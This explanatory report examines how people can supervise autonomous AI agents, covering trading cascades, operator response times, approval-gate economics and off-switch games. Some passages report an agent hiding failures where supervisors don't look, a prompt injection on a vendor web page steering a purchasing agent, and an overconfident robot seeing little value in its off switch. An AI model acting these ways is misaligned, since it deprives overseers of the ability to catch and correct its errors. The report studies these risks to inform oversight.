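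By November 2026, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Liquidity depends on traders who stand ready to buy when others want to sell. An agent that stops buying during a panic may be protecting its owner, but if all the agents stop, sellers have nobody to sell to. An approval gate would not help here, because the harm comes from orders the agents never place.

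The danger still seems to be mostly in the future. The Bank's committee concluded in November that agents appeared to have only a limited role in functions that the whole financial system depends on. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of the financial firms that answered a full survey in October used agents to support decisions that people controlled. It also reports that 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. These are shares of firms, however, and a few large firms with similar agents could move a market more than many small ones.

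### Who can see the combined effect

A firm can supervise the combined effect of its own agents by adding up their orders before sending them, instead of reviewing each order separately. It can also find out which agents share a model, a set of instructions or a source of data. Before deployment, it can give copies of all its agents the same false story and count how many sell. The method that Ross and colleagues used to compare models is practical for a firm, since testing seven models on 64 scenarios five times each takes only 2,240 answers. If most of the agents make the same mistake, the firm should set its limits on the assumption that all of them will act at once.

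A broker can do the same across all its customers' accounts, which no individual customer can see, but it can't see orders placed through other brokers. An exchange can see the orders its members send for the shares it lists, and can halt trading in those shares. It may notice that thousands of accounts are selling but not know that they all use the same model or read the same news feed. A pause allows time to correct a false story, but only if somebody realises that the story caused the sales.

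Probably only a public authority can collect this information across firms and markets. From March 2027, British regulators will require the firms they oversee to report which outside suppliers they depend on, which should show when many firms rely on one AI company. These reports may show much less about agents that private customers connect to their own accounts. The Bank of England also wants to be able to trace which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. Records of this kind would help assign responsibility, but they might not identify the model or the source of information behind a decision.

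Ross and colleagues propose that authorities audit how similar the models in use are, and suggest that regulators might require firms to disclose where their models come from. Firms are unlikely to diversify enough voluntarily, because each gains by choosing the most capable model available, even if a mixture would make the market safer.

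## Checking whether a person can intervene in time

A person watching an agent can prevent harm only if they can respond in the time available. The trading loss became intolerable in 50 seconds, which is too short for a person to respond on any plausible assumptions. The catalogue errors spread slowly enough for a person to stop them, if someone checks the catalogue in time. When the time available is a matter of minutes, whether a person can intervene depends on how long each part of the response takes.

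### The five parts of a response

Suppose an agent controls the cooling water of a chemical reactor that normally runs at 80°C. It cuts the flow by mistake, and the temperature climbs by 2°C a minute. An alarm sounds at 90°C. At 130°C the reaction produces heat faster than any cooling can remove it, and nobody can stop it after that. The temperature has to climb 50 degrees, from 80°C to 130°C, so the time available is 25 minutes.

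| Part of the response | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The temperature takes 5 minutes to reach the alarm, and the operator takes 1 more to see it | 6 |
| Diagnosing | The operator rules out a faulty sensor and finds that the water flow has dropped | 8 |
| Deciding | The operator chooses emergency cooling over shutting the reactor down | 2 |
| Acting | The operator takes control from the agent and opens the emergency valve | 3 |
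| The system's own delay | Cold water reaches the reactor and halts the rise | 4 |
| Total | | 23 |

On these average times, the operator would have two minutes to spare. If the total varies with a standard deviation of four minutes, the operator will be too late about three times in ten. The temperature may also rise faster as it climbs, because warmer chemicals react faster. If the rate doubles with every 20 degrees, the operator has only about 12 minutes, and the average response finishes ten minutes too late.

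A better operator can shorten only some of these parts. Someone who noticed the alarm, understood it and decided instantly would still need 12 minutes at the original rate to wait for the alarm, work the valve and wait for the water. The same breakdown applies to software, where acting might mean cancelling an agent's credentials, and the system's delay would include the time taken by any commands already queued.

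### When chemical plants count on an operator

Chemical engineers routinely make this comparison using a method called layers of protection analysis. They estimate how often a fault will occur, then reduce that estimate for each independent safeguard that could stop the fault from becoming an accident. If cooling fails once in ten years and a safeguard fails one time in ten, the accident should happen about once in 100 years. The guidance to IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic safety systems, includes the method.

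An operator who responds to an alarm can count as one of those safeguards, but only under strict conditions. Bridges (2017) bases these conditions on his experience as a safety consultant in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*. He usually wants the operator to be able to complete the response within half the time available. That half should be longer than five minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and longer than ten if they have to go out into the plant.

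At the reactor, the operator has 20 minutes from the alarm and should therefore need no more than ten. They need 14, even without the wait for the water, so an analyst following Bridges would give the plant no credit for the operator. If rehearsal cut diagnosis to three minutes and the decision to one, the operator would need eight minutes and qualify. Eight minutes would still be too slow if the temperature rise accelerated as described above.

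The operator must also be independent of whatever went wrong. Bridges doesn't let analysts assume that a person who caused a fault will correct it, because the tiredness, distraction or misunderstanding behind the first error is probably still there. Analysts also can't count a control system and an alarm that depends on it as separate safeguards. Many arrangements for supervising agents would break one of these rules. The owner who typed an ambiguous instruction is often the only person watching for its effects, and may be relying on a summary that the agent wrote.

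*Human IPLs and HEP IPLs* (2026) gives an example of two alarms for the same danger, a low level in a storage tank. The first doesn't count as a safeguard, because the example assumes an operator has already failed to respond to the level reading. The second comes from a separate safety system and leaves more than 60 minutes to switch tanks. It may count if the operator acts quickly enough, and the analysts recommend written instructions and a yearly drill for each operator.

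Drills matter because operators often have no time to look up a procedure. They are almost always doing other tasks when an alarm sounds, according to Bridges in *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011). He wants operators to practise enough to bring the chance of failing to respond in time below one in ten. He still thinks many companies are too reluctant to rely on people, who can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown.

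His figures are professional rules of thumb, and companies disagree about how much credit to give an operator for reducing the risk of an accident. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some give none, while others assume that a response to an alarm makes an accident 100 times less likely. A factor of 100 requires the operator to fail no more than once in 100 alarms, which would take a great many drills to demonstrate.

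### Minimum times in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers set a minimum period during which a plant's designer may not rely on people. If the plant can't remain safe for that long without help, the designer has to automate the response. The draft of the American standard now known as ANSI/ANS-58.8 set the period at five minutes for fairly common faults, ten for infrequent ones and 20 for the rarest and most severe. The drafters wanted operators to have time to recover from the initial stress, check that the automatic systems had worked, diagnose the fault and plan a response. They added at least 45 seconds for each control the operator would have to use. The published standard allows at least a minute per control, according to an industry paper on which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NRC (2008), commented.

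Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, tested the draft on 24 operator teams in a control-room simulator. They introduced ten faults and timed each team's first correct action. They compared the draft with the time within which 95 percent of teams would respond, because a safety rule has to cover slow teams too.

| Fault | Minimum in the draft | Time for 95 percent of teams |
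|---|---|---|
| Feedwater pump stops | 5 minutes | 55 seconds |
| Condenser tube leaks | 5 minutes | 5 minutes 22 seconds |
| Condenser loses vacuum | 5 minutes | 6 minutes 27 seconds |
| Steam relief valve fails | 10 minutes | 5 minutes 50 seconds |
| Fuel element is damaged | 20 minutes | 22 seconds |

The severity of a fault had no clear effect on response time, and Beare and colleagues called the minimum times arbitrary. Responses were fast when the alarm was specific and the right action obvious. They took minutes when operators had to work out which of several condensers was leaking, or walk to a back panel to find out which valve had failed. Real responses may well be slower, because a simulator probably causes little stress and timing stopped at the first correct action. The teams also left out required actions more than 5 percent of the time, although the data on this were limited.

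In 1995 the NRC's advisers opposed using a later edition of the standard to decide which actions needed automation, because its technical basis was not available for review. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000) repeated the concern.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses a longer minimum. Its guidance, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), says no one should need to intervene for about 30 minutes after the control room learns that a safety system has to act. ONR acknowledges that it did not derive the figure from a study of how long operators need. The reason it gives is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and facing many alarms they don't yet understand. The International Atomic Energy Agency also suggests 30 minutes, and 60 for work outside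 the control room.

For a 1982 cost estimate described in NRC's *Item B-17*, NRC staff assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on. They assumed that automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. The staff called the uncertainties in the estimate very large. If these assumptions are even roughly right, a person who barely has time to respond is much less reliable than one with time to spare.

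ONR accepts faster responses when there is almost nothing to diagnose. Its example is a crane driver, who is already engaged in the task, has few possible faults to consider and responds to all of them by stopping the crane. An agent's supervisor could have an equally simple job, but only if stopping the agent is safe and someone has decided beforehand that it is always the right response.

Operators of existing plants sometimes argue that their staff can respond in less than the minimum time. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, a 1996 change gave staff 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling to a new water supply after a small leak. The NRC rejected the justification, according to its *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997). The plant's simulator could not reproduce the hardest case, in which a valve failed to close automatically, and the analysis hadn't considered the mistakes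 staff might make. An owner who times a colleague pressing an agent's stop button under calm conditions also leaves out equipment failures and human mistakes. A more useful rehearsal would start with an ambiguous symptom and a stop button that doesn't work.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares when it lost control of one of its programs. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the American securities regulator, traces the failure to an incomplete software update. A technician installed new code on only seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and orders meant for the new code switched it on. The function originally stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but a change in 2005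 had disabled the count it relied on, so it now kept sending orders indefinitely.

In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 small customer orders. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million for each minute of trading.

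Knight's staff could have had much longer to respond. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the order router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled", a reference to the old function. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read messages of that type. If they had acted on the first one, they would have had nearly an hour and a half before the market opened.

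Senior staff noticed a problem at the open, when they saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display that limit or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these had come from.

The technology team then tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. As a result, customer orders triggered the old function on those servers too.

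Knight's staff were present throughout and saw the problem early, but they did not know its cause, and Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to incidents. The SEC concluded that its technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They could have disconnected the router without knowing why it was malfunctioning. Assuming the loss built up evenly, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

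Disconnecting the router would also have interrupted service to genuine customers, since it normally carried at least 1 percent of American share trading. That harm is hard to weigh properly in the first minutes of an emergency, which is a good reason to decide in advance when to disconnect. A written rule might require staff to disconnect the router whenever the account exceeds its limit, and to look for the cause afterwards. Staff would then not have to finish diagnosing the problem, the slowest part of many responses, before acting.

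### Why people are poor at watching

Knight's managers had only just begun trading for the day. People who have watched a reliable system for months are in a worse position. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process can increase the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator then gets little practice in ordinary control but has to take over when control is unusually difficult.

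The operator's picture of the situation also fades. Bainbridge described how people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over quickly from an automatic system doesn't have that time and can act only on minimal information. At Knight's rate of loss, half an hour of orientation would have cost about $300 million.

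Attention fades much sooner than skill. *Ironies of automation* (2020) quotes a passage in which Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 finding that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens on a display. An owner who plans to watch an agent's activity all day should therefore expect to miss things, and needs an alarm. A message counts as an alarm only if someone knows they have to act on it, as the 97 emails showed.

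Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong, makes a person's diagnosis less accurate. It can also make the response faster, because the person adopts the system's explanation without checking it. In a cascade, the person may quickly choose a remedy that makes things worse.

Some specialists think this tradition undervalues people. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the field for treating variation in human performance as a liability to control, when few of its solutions would work without people's ability to adapt. A cascade in 2003 offers some support. The operator at the Perry nuclear plant noticed trouble that FirstEnergy's failed alarms had not reported, although the company's staff made little use of the warning. People's ability to recognise something that no designer foresaw is most useful when they have time to investigate.

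### How supervising agents may weaken the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and go further, arguing that supervision weakens the abilities it depends on. Users are usually trying to get their own work done while supervising, and they begin to rely on shortcuts as approval fatigue sets in. Experienced programmers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. As users do less of the underlying work, they also lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes.

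Mitchell and colleagues warn that training could reinforce the decline. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely. An agent that can predict what its supervisor won't inspect could also confine its failures to those parts of its work.

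Mitchell and colleagues first consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The objection still has some force, because much of their evidence comes from users' own accounts, from other kinds of automation and from studies of people using chatbots, including one that measured brain activity during essay writing. The rate at which supervising agents erodes skill is still unknown, and Mitchell and colleagues call for research on how supervisors' abilities change in different workplaces.

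Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that people seldom study explanations closely and may trust an agent more because it offers one. Better tools also don't solve the problem of a supervisor who is exhausted or doesn't understand the work. To people who expect well-aligned agents to make supervision unnecessary, Mitchell and colleagues similarly reply that nobody has demonstrated agents that reliable, and that training on human preferences still depends on the judgement of people who are tired.

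Their remedies fall into six groups. Some would help a supervisor respond to a fast cascade, but others would slow the response down.

| Group | Example | Likely effect on response time |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The user records their own view before seeing the agent's | Lengthens the decision |
| Choice of what to review | The agent finishes a unit of work, then presents it all at once | Delays noticing a bad action within the batch |
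| Monitoring the supervisor | Someone plants known errors to see whether the user catches them | Reveals how long noticing takes |
| Training | Users regularly do the work without AI | Shortens diagnosis |
| Scheduling | Supervisors take breaks and rotate between tasks | Speeds up noticing, but each newcomer needs time to understand the situation |
| Job design | The supervisor gains nothing from approving the agent's work | Removes a reason to hesitate before stopping it |

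Deliberate friction is useful when a decision can wait, such as whether to let an agent delete an old database. It is dangerous once a cascade has begun, so people shouldn't have to explain their reasoning to use a stop button. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could misuse the results to judge the supervisors' performance.

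Planted errors are probably the most useful of these remedies for the response-time test, because they let the owner measure instead of guess. But before an owner can say with 95 percent confidence that people miss fewer than one error in ten, the standard Bridges sets for operators, the team must catch 29 planted errors in a row, each in time. A team of six with one drill per person each year would need almost five years, and the agent would have changed by then. A team that plants an error every week could do it in about seven months.

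## Comparing the harm that review prevents with what it costs

When an agent has to wait for approval before acting, even a slow reviewer can stop a mistake in time, but a slow reviewer also delays every action, including the good ones. Whether requiring approval is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong, how much harm its mistakes do and how well the reviewer spots them.

### The review rule

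Suppose an agent's proposed action has probability p of being wrong. A wrong action causes harm H, and a right one brings benefit B. If the agent acts without review, the average net benefit is (1 − p)B − pH.

A reviewer catches a wrong action with probability d, which cuts the expected harm to p(1 − d)H. The reviewer also refuses a good action with probability f, and so forgoes its benefit. The reviewer's time costs c, and the delay costs D on average. The average result with review is therefore (1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − d)H − c − D. Subtracting the result without review shows that review before action pays when:

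p·d·H > (1 − p)·f·B + c + D

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is what review costs. If the person only watches while the agent acts, D disappears, but d falls because the person has to stop the error in the time available.

### Three actions of one trading agent

The figures below are illustrative. The reviewer catches 70 percent of wrong actions and refuses 2 percent of good ones. A position limit is a cap on how much the agent may hold.

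| | Small order | Raising its own position limit | Cancelling all orders in a falling market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being wrong (p) | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Harm if wrong (H) | $500 | $5 million | $5,000 |
| Benefit if right (B) | $5 | $10,000 | Not needed |
| Reviewer's time (c) | $2 | $20 | Not needed |
| Delay (D) | $1 | $100 | $50,000 |
| Harm that review prevents | $0.35 | $70,000 | $700 |
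| Cost of review | $3.10 | $316 | Over $50,000 |
| Better choice | No review | Review | No review |

An agent that places 10,000 small orders a day makes about ten mistakes. Reviewing every order would prevent $3,500 of harm and cost about $31,000. If each review takes two minutes of a reviewer's time, at $2 per review, the work would also occupy more than 40 people for a full day.

The other two answers hold even if the estimates are poor. Reviewing requests for a higher position limit would still be worthwhile if only one request in 10,000 were wrong, or if the reviewer caught only one bad request in 100. Reviewing a request to cancel the agent's orders would prevent $1,000 of harm even with a perfect reviewer, and the delay would cost $50,000.

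The answer for small orders is less certain, because H has to include the harm from everything the order sets off. If the branching number is 0.9, each wrong order leads to an average of ten harmful events, counting itself. At $500 each, H becomes $5,000, and review prevents $3.50 of harm per order, slightly more than it costs. But a reviewer who sees one order at a time may not recognise a cascade, as in the false news story that misled 10,000 owners. If d is only 0.1, review prevents just 50 cents of harm per order.

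The rule also leaves out the option of forbidding the action. If the agent raises its position limit without review, the average result is a loss of about $90,000. With review, it is still a loss of about $20,500, because the reviewer misses three in ten bad requests. On these figures, the owner should not let the agent raise its limit unless the reviewer catches slightly more than 90 percent of bad requests. That threshold is close to the standard Bridges sets for plant operators.

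*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that approval fatigue can add to the cost of review. If checking small orders lowered d for limit requests from 0.7 to 0.6, each limit request would cost the owner another $10,000 on average.

### Widening exposure and reducing it

The trading agent needs permission to raise its limit but not to cancel its orders, and many systems have a similar asymmetry. An agent that waits before taking on more risk usually loses some profit at worst, but one that waits before reducing a risk stays exposed to it. If an agent reduces a risk by mistake, usually the only harm is the effort or expense of restoring the earlier position. FirstEnergy's operators faced a choice of this kind in 2003, when cutting off some customers could have averted the blackout.

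This presumption is sensible but can fail badly. The overnight sales and the Spanish power plants' disconnections were both meant to reduce a risk, but most of the harm fell on people whom the owner of the agent or plant had no reason to count. A broker or grid operator that counted them would use a much larger H.

Emergency actions are also more likely to be wrong than routine ones, because people and machines choose them with poor information. Knight Capital's staff, for example, made their problem worse by removing the working code.

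Stopping can itself be dangerous. During take-off, a pilot can safely stop the aircraft only up to a speed known as V1. Stopping from V1 is nearly always possible, but the risk grows as the aircraft approaches that speed, according to *Rejected Takeoff*, an article in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary. AIN (2015), an aviation news publisher, reported on an American review of about 430 million take-offs between 1958 and 2003. Pilots aborted 143,000 of them, and 97 of those ended in a fatal accident or serious damage to the aircraft. Only 21 percent of the 97 involved an engine failure. The figures don't show how many of the other aborted flights would have crashed if they had continued, so they can't settle whether pilots abort too often, but they show that an agent's designer can't assume that stopping is harmless.

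### When a machine should have the final say

The review rule compares having a reviewer with having none, but an owner could also use an automatic check. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a way to choose whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It picks the one with the better expected value, based on how likely a failure is, how likely each is to miss one or raise a false alarm, the harm from wrong decisions, and the benefit of right ones.

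For example, suppose a fault is present on 1 percent of occasions. A person misses 20 percent of faults and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other occasions. For a machine, the corresponding figures are 5 percent and 4 percent. Over 10,000 occasions, the machine misses 5 faults instead of 20 but raises 396 false alarms instead of 99. The machine is therefore the better choice only if a missed fault does more than about 20 times as much harm as a false alarm.

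Toshiyuki Inagaki showed that the result of this comparison can change within seconds. In *Adaptive Automation* (2003), he describes his mathematical model of a take-off in which a warning indicates an engine failure. The usual rule is to stop if the aircraft is below V1, the decision speed, and continue otherwise. The pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the warning, analyse the situation, decide and begin to brake. In the model, the sensor may raise a false alarm, the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate, and the harm from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances.

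Inagaki proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should have it when the aircraft is far below V1. Close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, who should have it depends on the situation. In the review rule's terms, D is small early in the take-off and very large near V1, while d falls because the pilot has no time to investigate.

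Many aviation specialists hold that a person must always keep the final authority, partly because computers fail too. If the computer can take over, pilots have to monitor it as well as do their own work. Inagaki concluded that conventional warnings do not effectively reduce accidents from rejected take-offs. The same paper found that pilots could keep authority throughout only with a different display, one that showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of leaving them to work out what "Engine failure" meant at their current speed. In later experiments, Inagaki and two colleagues found that better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority did.

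A machine can have final authority and still involve a person. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot of an approaching collision with the ground and takes over only if the pilot does not respond. He and two colleagues also simulated an emergency procedure for a leaking steam generator in a nuclear plant. They compared a computer that waited for approval, one that gave the operator a limited time to veto its action, and one that acted and then informed the operator. The limited veto gave the shortest expected completion time, but acting first put the least mental load on the operator. A veto period caps D, so it is useful when an agent's supervisor may be asleep, but it does not prevent errors that the supervisor would have caught if awake.

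### What it is worth to defer to a person

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a similar choice from the machine's side. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth zero. The robot tries to maximise the value to the person but is uncertain what U is.

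If the robot doesn't defer, the best it can do is act when E[U], the average of U over what the robot believes, is positive and switch off when it is negative. That is worth max(E[U], 0). A person who always decides correctly will allow the action only when U is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Deferring is therefore never worth less than not deferring, and it is worth more whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

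Suppose the action has a 90 percent chance of being worth $100 and a 10 percent chance of costing $500. Acting alone is worth $40 on average, and deferring to a perfect judge is worth $90. The $50 difference equals p·H, the harm prevented under the review rule when the reviewer catches every bad action, approves every good one and costs nothing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then considered a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. In their model, the chance that the person allows the action is 1/(1 + e^(−U/s)), where a larger s means a less reliable person. If s is $100 in the example, the person allows 73 percent of good actions and under 1 percent of bad ones, and deferring is worth about $65. If s is $500, the person allows 55 percent of good actions and 27 percent of bad ones. Deferring is then worth $36, so the robot would do better to act alone. The person still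 stops nearly three quarters of bad actions, but the value lost by refusing good actions is greater than the harm prevented. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off.

They also derived a general formula. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

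gain from deferring = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The gain grows with the robot's uncertainty if the person's decisions follow the value of the action closely enough. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise found that, with an imperfect human, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. An owner should therefore be wary of letting the agent estimate its own p, because an overconfident agent will see little or no value in review.

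The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the agent knows which of the two the deletion code is suited to. All four combinations are equally likely.

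| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person does best to refuse on the old system, where a mistake crashes the computer, and to approve on the new one. The average result is then 1. Even though the person is perfectly rational, the pair does better if the agent asks only about new-system code and runs old-system code at once, because old-system code can do little damage. This raises the average to 1.75.

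If the agent could tell the person which code it had, the person could choose correctly every time, for an average value of 2. So an approval request is more useful if it includes the facts that only the agent has. But Garber and colleagues proved that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes it best for the agent to defer less often. They also let switching off have a value other than zero, so their model can represent a shutdown that causes harm.

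Neither game includes a penalty for getting the person's answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds one for each question and another for waiting. An agent that lacks a piece of information can search for it or ask a busy person. Another search is worthwhile if its penalty is less than its chance of success multiplied by the penalty avoided by not needing the person, including the expected wait. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed, so eventually the agent should ask. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that has already asked should keep searching until five searches have failed. This rule works for missing facts, but it doesn't help an agent that is unaware it is making a mistake.

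### Errors that spread through unreviewed actions

The calculation so far treats each action separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a vendor's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival. The agent places 40 overpriced orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page might have placed one bad order.

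Their model asks what share of an agent's actions, a, should go without review. Reviewing one action costs c_r. An unreviewed action causes expected harm h, and this grows with a because errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The strength of the spread is β. The expected cost per action is:

T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first term is the cost of review and the second is the harm. To find the cheapest share, take the derivative, −c_r + h + 2βha, and set it to zero:

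a* = (c_r − h)/(2βh)

Because the harm term curves upwards, this is a minimum. If h is at least c_r, the best share is zero and the owner should review everything. If h is no more than c_r/(1 + 2β), the formula gives 1 or more, and the owner should review nothing. Between those values, it pays to review some of the actions. With β at 1.5, the results are:

| Harm as a share of review cost (h/c_r) | Best share without review |
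|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 percent |
| 0.3 | 78 percent |
| 0.5 | 33 percent |
| 0.8 | 8 percent |
| 1 or more | 0 percent |

Darapaneni and colleagues give an answer of 78 percent when harm is a third of the review cost, but their formula gives 67 percent for that ratio and 78 percent for a ratio of 0.3. A small error in measuring harm can therefore change the amount of review considerably.

Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the model's parameters, and they present the shape of its curve, not its numbers, as the lesson. The shape is also questionable, because the model assumes that reviewers catch every error, never refuse a good action and cause no delay. It also covers only how many actions to review, not which ones, although reviewing the riskiest tenth would prevent far more harm than reviewing a random tenth. Darapaneni and colleagues partly correct this by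 suggesting a separate share for each class of action, with full review wherever the law requires it.

The model's most serious weakness for fast cascades is that it caps harm per action at h(1 + β), however freely errors spread. In a real cascade, harm has no limit once the branching number, the average number of further errors each error triggers, reaches 1. Suppose that this number is 1.2 without review, and that review stops an error completely. If a share a of actions goes unreviewed, the branching number is 1.2a, and the harm per unreviewed action is h/(1 − 1.2a). The unreviewed share that minimizes the combined cost of review and harm is then (1 − √(h/c_r))/1.2. At a harm ratio of 0.3, this is 38 percent, compared with 78 percent in the original model. Even if h is very small, the owner has to review more than a sixth of the actions to keep the branching number below 1.

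Imperfect reviewers may fail to stop a cascade even if they review everything. If each error would trigger four others and reviewers catch 70 percent of them, the branching number is still 1.2, so the cascade would slow but continue.

### Whether people improve a machine's decisions

The rule depends on d and f, and experiments suggest that people often make a good machine's decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

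The human-AI pair beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which resembles an approval gate.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from one earlier study. The AI was 73 percent accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 percent accurate, and the two together were 69 percent accurate. The AI was also 73 percent accurate at identifying birds, but people alone reached 81 percent and the two together reached 90 percent. The AI made 27 errors in every 100 bird pictures and the pair made 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27. With hotel reviews, people must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues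 suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

Newer evidence shows the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier study. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. People with AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, although this finding is exploratory and may reflect other differences between the experiments. People also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated analysis.

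These averages are a good reason not to add a reviewer to every decision, but a weaker reason to remove one from dangerous decisions, because most of the experiments count every error equally. According to the 2024 study, a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent a few very harmful mistakes. A reviewer who caught 70 percent of the agent's bad limit requests could refuse half of the good ones and still be worth $65,000 a request compared with no review.

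Reviewers may not catch that many errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily found defects that caused visible failures. When the code passed the available checks, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have revealed it. An owner therefore needs separate values of d for obvious and hidden errors, and should use the lower one if the agent's worst mistakes would look normal to a reviewer.

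An agent's accuracy alone doesn't show how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that owners, besides planting known errors, re-examine past cases without time pressure and compare the results with decisions made under a normal workload. Owners can use this comparison to estimate f as well as d, because it shows which good actions the reviewers refused.

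### When nobody knows the odds

One could object that this comparison works for small orders but not for disasters, because nobody has reliable values of p and H for an event that has never happened. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing can't supply those values, because no one can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and most organisations can't afford thorough tests of many-step behaviour.

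The objection matters less when a wide range of estimates leads to the same answer. The owner could justify dropping review of position limits only by showing that fewer than about one request in 11,000 is wrong. That would take roughly 33,000 requests without an error, so an owner without such a record should keep the review.

An unknown H is a bigger problem. Suppose that 99 percent of wrong limit increases cost $10,000 and 1 percent cost $500 million, so that the average is still about $5 million. A firm that had made 100 of these mistakes would have a 37 percent chance of never having seen a large loss. If it hadn't seen one, it would estimate H at $10,000 and the harm prevented at $140, which is less than the $316 cost of review, and so would remove the reviewer even if it had kept careful records.

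Expected harm can also understate the risk of bankruptcy. Suppose an action has a one in 100,000 chance of bankrupting a firm worth $10 million, and review would catch 70 percent of those cases. Review then prevents $70 of expected harm per action, so a review that costs $100 fails the rule. But if the firm takes 1,000 such actions a day without review, it has a 92 percent chance of going bankrupt within 250 trading days. Reviewing every action only lowers that chance to 53 percent.

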